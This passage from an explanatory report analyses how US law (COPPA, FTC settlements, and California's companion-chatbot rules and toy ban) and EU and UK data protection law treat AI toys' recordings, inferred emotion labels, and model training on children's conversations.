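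Deleting a log does not change a model already trained on it, because the model's parameters are stored separately and the software that runs the model never reads the log. Regulators in the United States have therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the models as well, which the next section covers. In Europe, a related legal question is whether a model can itself be personal data.

If a company deletes the girl's conversation too early, it may be unable to make the model forget it. According to the paper on speech emotion recognition, existing unlearning methods need both the data to be forgotten and the rest of the training data. The company should remove her examples from the training set, retrain or adjust the model, and only then erase the last copy of the conversation.

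## United States law: COPPA and the new state rules

American law controls the records of a child's conversation much more closely than the models that companies train on them. Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it through a rule. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the latest amendments and the reasons for them. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. California has added its own laws on chatbots and toys, including a four-year ban on selling chatbot toys for children under 16.

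### Whom COPPA covers

COPPA protects the personal information of children under 13. It applies to operators, the companies that run a commercial website or online service and collect this information or have someone else collect it for them. An operator has to comply if its service is aimed at children or if it actually knows that it is collecting information from a child.

A chatbot toy sends speech to its maker's servers, so it relies on an online service, and a talking dinosaur is plainly aimed at children. When the intended audience is less obvious, the FTC weighs all the circumstances, including the subject matter and the use of animated characters. The amendments add examples of evidence it may consider, such as marketing plans, customer reviews and the ages of people who use similar services. A maker that labelled a toy bear "14+" would probably still have to comply if its advertisements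 showed six-year-olds.

It is harder to say whether COPPA covers smart speakers. Their makers sell them to adults, and the operator of a general-audience service has no duty to investigate its users' ages. If a six-year-old uses a parent's speaker and the company has no indication that the user is a child, COPPA may not apply to what the child says. It does apply if the company offers a children's section or the family sets up a child's profile.

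The COPPA Rule does not cover nonprofits that are exempt from the FTC Act, so it leaves out much university research. Consent for a recording study therefore usually depends on research ethics rules and the researchers' own promises.

### What counts as personal information

The Rule lists eleven kinds of personal information, including names, home addresses, telephone numbers, audio files that contain a child's voice, and biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise a person automatically. The last entry covers information about the child or her parents that the operator collects online from the child and combines with another identifier on the list. A device's serial number can be such an identifier, so a company cannot avoid this entry just by leaving out the child's name.

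| Record in the invented example | Personal information under COPPA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Yes | It contains a child's voice |
| Transcript | Yes, if the company stores it with her name, account or device number | She supplied it, and it concerns her and her parents |
| Emotion label, "sad, 0.71" | Unsettled | It cannot identify her, and the company computed it |
| "Memory" summary | Very probably, on the same condition as the transcript | It restates what she said about herself and her parents |

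The FTC's original plan would have given the emotion label a clearer status. In January 2024, the agency proposed to include "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" among biometric identifiers. Many companies and trade groups objected that the phrase was vague and covered data that did not identify anyone. Some warned that it would hold back connected toys and speech-enabled apps for children with disabilities. Several consumer groups wanted the FTC to go further and cover everything derived from biometric data. A coalition of children's advocates feared that companies would use such data for profiling, "neuromarketing" and keeping children engaged.

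The FTC dropped the phrase because COPPA lets it add an identifier to the list only if the identifier allows someone to contact a specific person, and it accepted that some derived data cannot currently do that. It said it had been thinking of templates, the numerical versions of a face or fingerprint that recognition software compares. The final Rule instead gives voiceprints, facial templates, faceprints and gait patterns as examples.

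A label such as "sad" is therefore not a biometric identifier, but the speech encoder output used to produce it might be, because it also carries information about the speaker. Companies asked the FTC to cover only identifiers that an operator uses for recognition. The agency refused, partly because operators could then collect sensitive data and keep it for later use. A toy maker that deleted the girl's audio but kept the encoder's output might still hold a biometric identifier if that output could be used to recognize her voice.

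The broad last entry on the list could also cover the label. Industry groups asked the FTC to confirm that the entry excludes inferences about a child. A consumer group asked it to confirm that they are included, arguing that companies use inferences to sort people for marketing and that a wrong or embarrassing one can do harm. The FTC left the wording unchanged. It reasoned that COPPA regulates the collection of information from a child, so the law does not cover inferences from other sources. For example, it would not cover a guess about a girl's mood based on her mother's shopping.

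The agency did not extend this reasoning to inferences from the child's own words or voice. A toy maker could argue that it collected only a recording and created the label itself. A regulator could reply that the label is information about the child that the company obtained from her voice and filed under her account. If the toy maker's argument holds, her parents have no right under COPPA to see the label or have it deleted, and COPPA's retention limits do not apply to it.

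Even then, the maker could not infer emotions in secret. The audio is personal information, and analysing it for emotion is a use of it. The maker must tell parents how it intends to use the information it collects and get their consent first. COPPA thus regulates inferring an emotion from a recording more clearly than it regulates the inferred emotion itself.

### What parents consent to

With some narrow exceptions, an operator needs verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. The method must be reasonably likely to reach a parent and not the child. Approved methods include a signed form, a payment-card transaction, a call to trained staff, and a comparison of the parent's face with an identity document. An operator that discloses nothing to third parties may instead use an email or text message followed by a further step, such as a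 confirmation. The FTC added text messages in 2025 but kept the condition on disclosure, because a child could easily answer a message herself.

The notice to parents must state what information the operator wants to collect, how the operator will use it, and which third parties will receive it, by name or category. A longer online notice must give both the names and the categories of those third parties, along with the operator's retention policy.

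An operator may not require a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity, and the FTC applies this prohibition even when a parent has consented. A toy that tells stories has no obvious need for video of the child's face, so a maker that required it for play would have a weak defense. The agency considered clarifying how the prohibition applies to a whole service, not just one game within it, but left the text unchanged after receiving conflicting comments.

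Parents can also review what the operator has collected, forbid its further use and have it deleted. The operator may respond by ending the service. In the invented example, the girl's parents could demand to see what she said about their shouting. COPPA protects children from companies by giving their parents control, but it gives the children no say.

One family's consent does not cover a visiting friend. The COPPA Rule requires consent from a parent of each child whose information the operator collects, and it has no exception for visitors.

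Once parents have consented, the Rule does little to stop a company from using a child's mood to prolong play, as long as its notice discloses this. In 2024, the FTC proposed a narrower limit, which would have barred operators from using information collected without consent under two of the Rule's exceptions to encourage children to use a service. It withdrew the proposal after objections that the wording would also cover homework reminders and might restrict lawful speech. The agency can still act against harmful engagement techniques under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices.

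### Audio that a company uses once and deletes

The amendments add to the Rule an exception for voice commands that the FTC had applied as a policy since 2017. An operator does not need parental consent to collect an audio file of a child's voice if it collects no other personal information, uses the file only to answer the child's specific request, does not disclose the file and deletes it immediately afterwards. The operator must still describe this practice in its online notice.

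The exception suits a child who asks a device to play a song. It fits the toy in the invented example badly, even if the maker deletes the girl's eleven seconds of audio at once, because the maker has also stored what she said, written a note about her family and linked both to an account. Producing a "sad" label for the parents' app and training a speech recogniser on the clip are further purposes. The makers of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 all promise to delete audio promptly, but that meets only one of the exception's conditions.

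No equivalent exception covers images. kidSAFE, an industry programme that the FTC has approved to certify operators, suggested extending the exception to images that an operator deletes after use, such as a photograph that is turned into a cartoon avatar. The FTC found too little evidence to support a wider exception. An operator whose robot sent pictures of a child's face to a server to guess her mood would therefore need consent, even if the server deleted each picture within a second.

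COPPA covers information collected online, so processing inside the device is different. If a baby monitor detected crying with its own chip and sent the parents only an alert, the maker would probably have collected no audio. The law and the privacy argument therefore both favour on-device processing, though a maker that later uploaded the clips "to improve detection" would lose the legal advantage.

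### Training by another company

The 2025 amendments address AI training mainly by requiring operators to obtain separate parental consent before disclosing children's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Operators already had to let parents agree to collection and use without agreeing to such disclosure. The FTC has said that disclosures to "train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral, and it treats advertising and the sale of data the same way.

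Parents must give this consent freely and through an action separate from their first consent. The operator can ask for it when parents set up the toy, or later, when a feature first requires the disclosure. An operator may not withhold the service from a child whose parents refuse. The FTC removed a sentence stating this prohibition from the final text, but only because it considered that the older Rule already contained it.

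Advertising groups and other opponents called a separate consent requirement redundant. They predicted "consent fatigue", in which parents approve repeated requests without reading them, and some feared the requirement would harm independent research. Supporters answered that it would reduce the flow of children's data to brokers and give parents a real choice. A second request can only help if parents read it, but it at least stops a company from hiding permission for AI training in the general consent parents give to make the toy work.

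Whether a supplier is a "third party" depends on what it does with the data. The Rule excludes a company that only supports the service's internal operations and uses the information for nothing else. If the toy maker in the example sends the girl's transcript to a supplier whose language model writes a reply, and the supplier then discards the transcript, no separate consent is necessary. If the supplier also trains its next model on the transcript, it is using the data for its own purpose, so the toy maker must get separate consent first. The toy maker also needs written assurances that its suppliers will keep the data secure.

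The same reasoning applies to a transfer to a sister company. The FTC explains that an operator needs separate consent before disclosing information to any entity other than the one providing the service or those supporting it. Without that consent, a technology group that bought a toy maker could not pass the conversations to another subsidiary for model training. The group might have more freedom if the toy maker itself did the training, or if the buyer became the operator of the toy.

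Two limits weaken the protection. The sentence about AI appears in the FTC's explanation and not in the Rule itself, which refers only to "integral" disclosures, so courts or a later Commission could give it less weight. The definition of disclosure also covers only information in identifiable form, so a company might strip the names from transcripts and argue that it needed no consent. That argument would be weak if the girl's sentence came with details that pointed to her family, but outsiders would rarely see the dataset to check.

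### A company that trains its own models

Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) describes the changes as requiring consent for use in AI training. That description is broader than the separate-consent rule, which applies only when an operator discloses personal information to a third party.

Suppose the toy maker copies the girl's transcript to its own servers and fine-tunes its own model on it. The Rule defines disclosure as the release of personal information, and release as sharing or transferring it to a third party. No third party has received the transcript, so the maker does not need the separate consent. The same would be true if the maker rented the servers, as long as the hosting firm only ran them.

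The gap is only partial, because consent to collection must also cover use, and the notice must explain how the operator intends to use the information. If the notice did not mention training, starting to train would probably be a material change, and the operator would need fresh consent. Parents can also forbid further use at any time.

Under COPPA, parents can refuse to let a toy's maker disclose their child's conversations to a supplier for training, and the child can keep using the toy. If the maker does the training itself, a parent who objects risks losing the service. COPPA's ban on demanding more information than an activity needs does not obviously help, because the toy collects the same conversations whether or not the maker later trains on them.

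Much then depends on how plainly the maker describes its purpose. The FTC requires a notice to be clear, understandable and complete. But its explanation gives improving the service as an example of a purpose an operator may state, and companies have used "improve" to cover model training. A parent who agrees to improvements may expect bug fixes, not model training. Common Sense Media told the FTC that operators should remove identifying details from most, if not all, children's data used in machine learning and use it only in aggregate. The final Rule does not require this.

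There is a case for treating training by a toy maker differently from training by its suppliers. Each new recipient adds a place from which the data can leak, and parents have a direct relationship with the toy maker but not with its suppliers. But a model can memorise a child's words whether the maker or a supplier trains it, so the distinction does more to limit the spread of the records than to limit what training does with them. It may also encourage large companies to do the training themselves. The simplest fix would be to require separate consent for any training beyond what the child's own toy needs, whoever does it.

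### Limits on keeping the records

An operator may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes for which it was collected. The amended Rule adds that the operator may not keep the information indefinitely. The operator must publish in its online notice a written policy that states the purposes of collection, the business need for keeping the information and a deadline for deleting it.

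Industry groups asked for exceptions to cover fraud prevention, saved game scores and lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused, but it allows an operator to keep data for a fixed period after a child last uses the service if there is a business need. A 90-day limit on transcripts easily meets this standard. A policy that starts the retention period only when a customer closes an account is harder to defend, because many families will stop using the toy without closing the account.

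The amendments do not stop a company from making training one of its stated purposes. The FTC had proposed to forbid keeping data for any "secondary purpose" but deleted the phrase, explaining that operators may have several purposes if they disclose them all. A maker could therefore keep transcripts for a year to train a model if it told parents and the year was reasonably necessary. It could not keep them for as long as they might be useful for training future models.

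In the invented example, the limit covers the audio, the transcript and probably the memory summary, each of which needs a deletion date. Whether it also covers the emotion label depends on how the Rule treats inferences, which is unsettled. The Rule sets no date for deleting a model trained on these records. It defines deletion as removing personal information so that the operator no longer keeps it in retrievable form. A company might argue that a trained model contains nothing retrievable, but that argument would be weak if the model, when prompted, completed a sentence a child had said.

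### Enforcement and the deletion of models

FTC settlements have covered models as well as data. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million over a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The settlement also required the companies to delete the data and destroy any algorithms they had built with it.

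That remedy covers both the trained model and the logs, and it removes the profit from unlawful collection. But the companies agreed to it to end a case, so their agreement does not establish that COPPA requires every operator to destroy such a model. The remedy works best when a company has trained its own small model. If a child's data formed a tiny part of the training set for a large general model, the same order would destroy a product used by millions of people, and a court might well hesitate to issue it.

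The 2023 Alexa case involved the product closest to a child's toy. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully carried out parents' requests to delete them. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The order required it to delete the accounts of children who no longer used Alexa and barred it from creating or improving products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. It restricted future training but left existing speech models in place, so it was more lenient on this point than the Kurbo order.

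The 2025 case against Apitor, a Chinese company that makes programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14, concerned location data rather than conversations. According to the FTC, families had to install Apitor's app to program the robot, and the app contained another company's software that could collect children's location. The Record reports that Apitor claimed in its privacy policy to comply with COPPA, and that its $500,000 penalty was suspended because it could not pay.

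A toy maker can therefore break the law through a component it did not write. The suspended penalty also shows the limits of fines against small foreign companies, which sell many of the cheapest toys. The FTC estimates that the Rule covers about 6,140 operators, 94% to 98% of them small businesses.

Penalties for large companies can be far higher. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube, and a federal judge approved the order in December 2025, according to the FTC. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* reports a $400 million agreement over claims that TikTok illegally collected data from children under 13. That sum may not be final. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in September to approve a settlement, apparently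 the same one, that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company.

The FTC can also investigate without accusing a company of breaking the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act authorises broad inquiries into a company's business or an industry, and Alston & Bird (2025) describes the agency's use of this power to study chatbots and the mental health of children and teenagers. Such a study could show what companies do with inferred moods on their own servers, but it does not itself impose any duty on them.

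### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, regulates conversations with AI more directly than COPPA does. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that respond in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A plush toy that remembers a child's name and asks about the previous day fits that description well, while a speaker that only sets timers does not.

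An operator must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish the details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content (Mayer Brown, 2025). From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

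These duties suit a teenager at a keyboard better than a six-year-old with a soft toy. A young child cannot do much with a helpline number, and few children play with a toy for three hours without a break. SB 243 requires software to detect one kind of distress, but not to infer emotions in general. None of the duties that Mayer Brown describes limits training AI on children's conversations.

A stricter bill, SB 1119, would add oversight of the company itself. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly passed an amended version on 31 August 2026 and returned it to the Senate. The version summarised in mid-September by GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) would require the company to assess risks to children every year, including how likely each harm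 is, and to have its compliance independently audited.

Such an assessment could examine emotion inference if it created a safety risk, for example by sending parents false alarms or by using a child's loneliness to prolong a chat. An auditor with access to company records could also check a claim that conversations are never used for training far better than a parent could. But neither practice appears by name in the summary, and the audit reports would be confidential, so parents would benefit only if the authorities acted on the findings.

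The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed the March version unless it was amended. The Chamber objected to the bill's terms, not to regulating chatbots for children. It preferred legislation to a ballot initiative because companies have a say when the Legislature writes a law.

### California's ban on chatbot toys

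For toys, California has gone beyond assessment to a temporary ban. SB 867 became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). From 1 January 2027, it bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot, or offering them to retailers. The ban covers toys for children under 16, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, and expires on 1 January 2031 under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867*.

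Supporters argue that the toys went on sale before anyone had shown they were safe. Children Now (2026), which sponsored the bill, called existing toy rules outdated and wanted four years to modernise them so that children would not be test subjects. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the bill's author cited toys that gave sexual advice or explained where to find knives, and the death by suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida who had become attached to a chatbot. The toy tests are more relevant evidence because the Florida case, though it shows how badly a chatbot can fail a distressed teenager, involved neither a toy nor a young child.

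The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the bill was too broad and would only postpone the hard questions. The foundation feared that the draft, which then covered products for children under 18, would include tutoring tools. The Legislature has since lowered the limit to under 16, which answers part of this criticism, but the ban could still cover a playful reading tutor for eight-year-olds. The objection about delay holds at any age limit, because lawmakers will need standards for safe toys in 2031 and the ban does not itself produce any.

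The pause would prevent companies from collecting data from children whose parents would otherwise have bought these toys, which goes further than requiring consent. It would not affect toys already in Californian homes or conversations already stored on company servers. It also does not mention emotion inference or AI training. A robot that labelled a child's face "angry" but could not hold a conversation would remain legal to sell, as would a baby monitor that claimed to explain a cry.

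Shops outside California can still sell the toys, but Amazon has unlisted most of them, according to LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026). Amazon's decision affects buyers well beyond California, though the company can reverse it without a legislative vote. The decision also gives parents no rights over data that a toy has already collected.

### Proposals in Congress

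COPPA 2.0, a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Bill Cassidy reintroduced in 2025, would extend COPPA's protections to users under 17 and ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

Raising COPPA's age limit would help a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot about her parents, since the law now gives her no protection. It would not help the six-year-old in the invented example, who is already covered. She would benefit more from a rule that an emotion inferred from a child's own voice is personal information, and from a right for parents to refuse AI training on their child's conversations without losing the toy.

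## European data protection law for children

The emotion label's legal status is clearer in Europe than under COPPA. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers that this includes opinions and assessments. "Sad, 0.71", stored under the girl's account, is therefore her personal data, even though it is a software guess and probably wrong. She has a right to see it, and because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, her parents could ask the toy maker to correct it.

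People in the toy and app industries often use "GDPR-K" as shorthand for the GDPR's provisions on children, mainly Article 8, but it is not a separate law. Toy makers must follow the whole regulation, including the parts that don't mention children, even if they are based outside the EU and offer their toys to people there. The GDPR gives rights over a child's data to the child, whereas COPPA gives them to her parents. Parents normally exercise these rights for a six-year-old, but she keeps them as she grows up.

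### Consent and the age limit

Article 6 requires a company to have a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for. A toy maker would usually choose between consent, necessity for a contract, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests applies when the company has a good reason to process the data and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

Article 8 concerns only consent. Under the text in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, children aged 16 or over can consent on their own to online services offered directly to children. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so. Member states may lower the limit to 13. Austria chose 14 and Belgium 13, but a six-year-old is under the limit in every member state.

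According to *What are the rules about an ISS and consent*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Article 8 adds conditions for companies that choose to rely on consent to use children's data. It does not require companies always to get consent. "Information society service" (ISS) is the legal term for most online services.

In the invented example, the toy maker could argue that it has to process the girl's voice and words to fulfil its contract with her parents, since the toy cannot answer her otherwise. If that is right, it does not need consent for this processing. The same argument does not cover the emotion label or training, because the toy could tell her a story without either. If the maker relies on consent for these, it should ask for each separately, and it would struggle to defend letting the girl play only if her parents agree.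 Parents who object to training would then be better placed than under COPPA. But the maker can avoid asking for consent by relying on legitimate interests instead, and most of the European debate about AI training is about that choice.

The adults whose voices are in the recording have the same rights as the girl, and so would a visiting friend.

### Whether an inferred emotion is sensitive data

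Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A toy maker would most likely use the exception for explicit consent. Emotions are not a special category, though an emotion label could fall under two of the listed categories.

Article 9 of the GDPR covers biometric data only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of changes to the GDPR, distinguishes two ways of identifying someone: comparing a person with everyone in a database, and confirming a claimed identity with a one-to-one comparison. A classifier that outputs "sad" does neither. If a toy also used a girl's voice to tell her from her brother, Article 9 would cover that use. The AI Act defines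 biometric data more broadly, without requiring that it identify anyone, as the next section explains.

The other category is health, which includes mental health. A single label of "sad" describes a passing mood, and few lawyers would call it health data, but "shows signs of anxiety" clearly is. Cases between these are harder to classify, such as six months of emotion labels that a company charts for parents under the heading "emotional wellbeing".

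The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that made officials publish details about their partners, and held that a name was sensitive data if readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else. The 2024 ruling suggests that uncertainty alone does not take data out of Article 9, so a toy maker probably could not avoid the article by arguing that its labels are too unreliable to reveal anything about a child's mental health. That argument would also be weak coming from a company that sells the labels to parents.

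| Record in the invented example | Personal data? | When Article 9 would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Audio file | Yes, the girl's and the adults' | If the maker uses the voice to recognise who is speaking |
| Transcript | Yes | If she mentions something such as an illness or her family's religion |
| Emotion label | Yes | If the maker uses a run of labels to judge her mental health |
| "Memory" summary | Yes, the whole family's | If it records something like "has panic attacks" |

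An alert about self-harm would almost certainly contain health data, so a feature that protects children can face stricter rules than a trivial one. Parents' explicit consent would normally be enough to meet those rules. Article 9 of the GDPR also allows processing to protect someone's life when that person cannot legally consent, which could cover an emergency but not a daily log of a child's moods.

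### Emotion analysis in the Budapest Bank case

European regulators have rarely ruled on emotion inference, and the best-known decision concerns adults. Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of its customer service calls. According to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the software searched for keywords and assessed the speaker's emotional state, and the bank stored the results with each call. It used them to monitor quality, prevent complaints and rate its staff. On 8 February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that this broke the law and fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €675,000.

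William Fry's *Hungarian data protection authority issues largest fine to date to a bank* describes several failings by the bank. Its privacy notice did not mention the voice analysis or its purpose, so customers had no real chance to object. It relied on legitimate interests without properly weighing its customers' interests against its own. It had carried out impact assessments and recognised that some of the processing was high-risk, but did nothing to reduce the risk. CEE Legal Matters' *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* adds that the authority refused to let companies use legitimate interests as a last resort when no other legal basis fits.

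The authority also drew attention to how poorly the software predicted customers' emotions, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. Accuracy matters legally because a company must show that the processing is necessary for its aim, and software that mostly misreads people does little to achieve any aim. A toy maker would struggle to show necessity, given how often such software misreads children.

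The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings the national regulators together. Its *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists every article the bank infringed. The list includes the rules on using data for a new purpose but not Article 9, so the bank lost without any finding that a customer's inferred emotion was sensitive data.

Accounts of the outcome differ slightly. CEE Legal Matters reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, while Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) explains that the bank could continue if it narrowed the data, produced a valid impact assessment and identified a valid legal basis. On the second account, the decision does not ban emotion analysis. A toy maker that explained its emotion software clearly to parents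 would avoid the bank's most obvious mistake, but it would still have to justify the processing, and a child in bed has a stronger claim to be left alone than a customer who phones a bank. The decision binds only Budapest Bank, though other authorities can follow its reasoning.

### Training as a second purpose

The toy maker received the girl's words because she wanted an answer. Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbids it to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. If the new use is not based on consent or a specific law, Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider when deciding whether that use is compatible, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as replacing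 names with codes.

Using the girl's recording to correct the toy's speech recognition is fairly close to the original purpose, since she would benefit from a toy that understood her. Fine-tuning a language model on what she confided about her parents is further from that purpose. Giving the transcript to a supplier to train a general-purpose model is further still, and she was speaking in her bedroom to something she thought was a friend. A maker that names training as a purpose from the start avoids the compatibility test but still needs a legal basis for training.

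Companies may want to rely on the GDPR's research exception, which treats later use of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. Under the Council's June draft, research can also serve commercial interests, but researchers should work autonomously and independently and add to society's general knowledge. Product tuning by a toy company would seldom qualify, though a published study of how to recognise young children's speech might.

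Without consent, the maker would probably rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. In December 2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that this basis can justify both developing and using AI models. Ireland's regulator had requested the opinion, and had also asked when a model counts as anonymous and what follows from unlawful training. Velli (2024) sets out the three-step test for relying on legitimate interests. The company must identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and balance it against the rights of the people concerned.

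The toy maker has a legitimate interest in making toys that understand small children better. It is harder to show that using their bedtime conversations is necessary, because the company could pay families to take part in recording sessions, as researchers do, and would then have little need for those conversations. In the balancing step, companies must give particular weight to a child's interests under Article 6. This does not ban the practice, but an argument that barely succeeds for adults may fail for six-year-olds, who cannot reasonably expect their words to be used to train AI.

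A company can improve its chances by reducing the impact on the people concerned. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the Board's examples of such measures include an unconditional opt-out and a delay between collecting data and training on it, which gives people time to use their rights. A delay would suit toys well because parents often learn what a toy records only after reading its transcripts for a few weeks. By then, a company that trains every night would already have used those transcripts.

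The Opinion does not settle how data protection law applies to toys, because the Board expressly left out special categories of data, automated decisions, the compatibility of purposes and impact assessments, all of which matter for a child's conversations.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the girl's rights cover only the training data. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that the Board decided not every model trained on personal data is anonymous and told regulators to assess each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting a person's data from it and the likelihood of obtaining that data through ordinary questions must both be insignificant, taking into account all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use.

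The Board applies this standard to each person whose data went into the model, so a low average is not enough. A maker could show that its toy's model reveals nothing about 9,999 children and still fail because the model, given a short prompt, completes Ottilie Marsh's unusual name and her nightly goodnights to Pickle. In the Board's view, a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be anonymous, since it is designed to produce that person's data.

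The Board also considered what happens when a company trains a model unlawfully, for instance on children's conversations without a valid legal basis. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* distinguishes developing a model from deploying it, and how unlawful training affects deployment depends on what the model retains and who uses it.

| Situation | Effect on later use |
|---|---|
| The model retains personal data and the same company uses it | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the use unlawful |
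| The model retains personal data and another company uses it | The second company should have checked, in proportion to the risk, whether the training was lawful |
| The company has made the model truly anonymous | The GDPR no longer applies to the model, so the earlier breach does not affect its use |

Regulators can fine the company for the training in all three cases, and the Board says they can also order it to erase an unlawfully used dataset or the model itself. Kurbo's owner accepted a similar remedy in the United States. The rule in the last row usefully encourages companies to remove children's data from their models, but a company that succeeds keeps the commercial benefit of the unlawful training.

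For a toy that uses a supplier's model, the middle row matters most. The maker cannot inspect the supplier's training data, but it can ask whether the data included children's conversations. A refusal to answer would be a reason for doubt.

Article 21 gives a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to use someone's data. After an objection, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests, and it is hard to think of such grounds for training on one particular child's data. Article 17 gives a right to erasure, with a specific ground for data that a company collected from a child through an online service. Under the regulation's explanatory recitals, an adult can use this right to erase data she consented to share as a child. For example, at 20, the girl could ask the toy maker to delete what she said about her parents at six.

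After a company erases the log of a child's conversations, a model trained on it might remain. If the model still contains the child's data, the right to erasure in principle covers the model too, but no developer can yet reliably remove the influence of one child's data without retraining. Her parents would do better to object before training starts, which they can do only if the company tells them beforehand.

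### Automated decisions, impact assessments and Replika

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions, including explicit consent, but Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals guide how the articles are interpreted but are not binding, and European regulators have read this one as strong advice against using the exceptions for children.

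Most of what a toy does, such as choosing a gentler story because it labelled a child "sad", has too little effect on anyone to fall under Article 22. An automatic report to a school that a child seemed disturbed would have a significant effect, and an automatic referral to social services might too. Article 22 no longer applies if a trained person reviews the conversation and decides, which adds a legal reason to the practical ones for human review of abuse alerts. The Council's June draft would make a small change, clarifying that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

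Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The ICO requires one from every company that intends to use children's data to offer them an online service. A serious assessment of an emotion-reading toy would estimate how often its alarms are wrong, which is probably most of the time. It would then have to propose a remedy, which Budapest Bank failed to do. Companies need not publish these assessments, so parents seldom see them. The Council's June draft would replace the national lists of processing that requires an assessment with a single EU list. Whether that list includes children's toys would affect every toy maker that sells in Europe.

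Italy's data protection authority has applied the GDPR directly to a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the virtual friend Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of any real age check. The order cut off the service while the investigation continued. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for failing to identify a valid legal basis for its processing and giving users inadequate information. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. A toy maker could not use Luka's excuse that it never intended to serve children.

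### The UK's children's code

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Article 8 of the British government's copy of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets 13 as the age from which children can consent to online services processing their data. The ICO has added a statutory code, the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the children's code, for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The ICO takes the code into account when it enforces the law.

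One of the code's 15 standards covers connected toys and devices. The ICO expects makers to explain their use of data before purchase and during set-up, to allow for several users of different ages, and to avoid collecting data passively. A toy could meet the last expectation with a light that comes on whenever it is recording. A toy that listens continuously once a child picks it up, like the one in the invented example, fits badly with this standard even with a light, because a six-year-old under a blanket will not keep checking it.

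Other standards affect emotion inference more directly. Companies should switch off profiling by default unless they have a compelling reason to keep it on that takes account of the child's best interests. Labelling a child's moods over time is profiling, so a toy maker without such a reason would have to leave it off until somebody turned it on. Companies also should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, or use design techniques that nudge children into giving up more data.

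In October 2022 the ICO also warned organisations that emotion analysis was immature, might never work and could discriminate against some groups. It said it had not yet seen a product that met data protection requirements. Speech models have changed a good deal in the four years since, but the tests on children's speech give little reason to think that the ICO's doubts are out of date for toys.

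### Proposed changes on AI training

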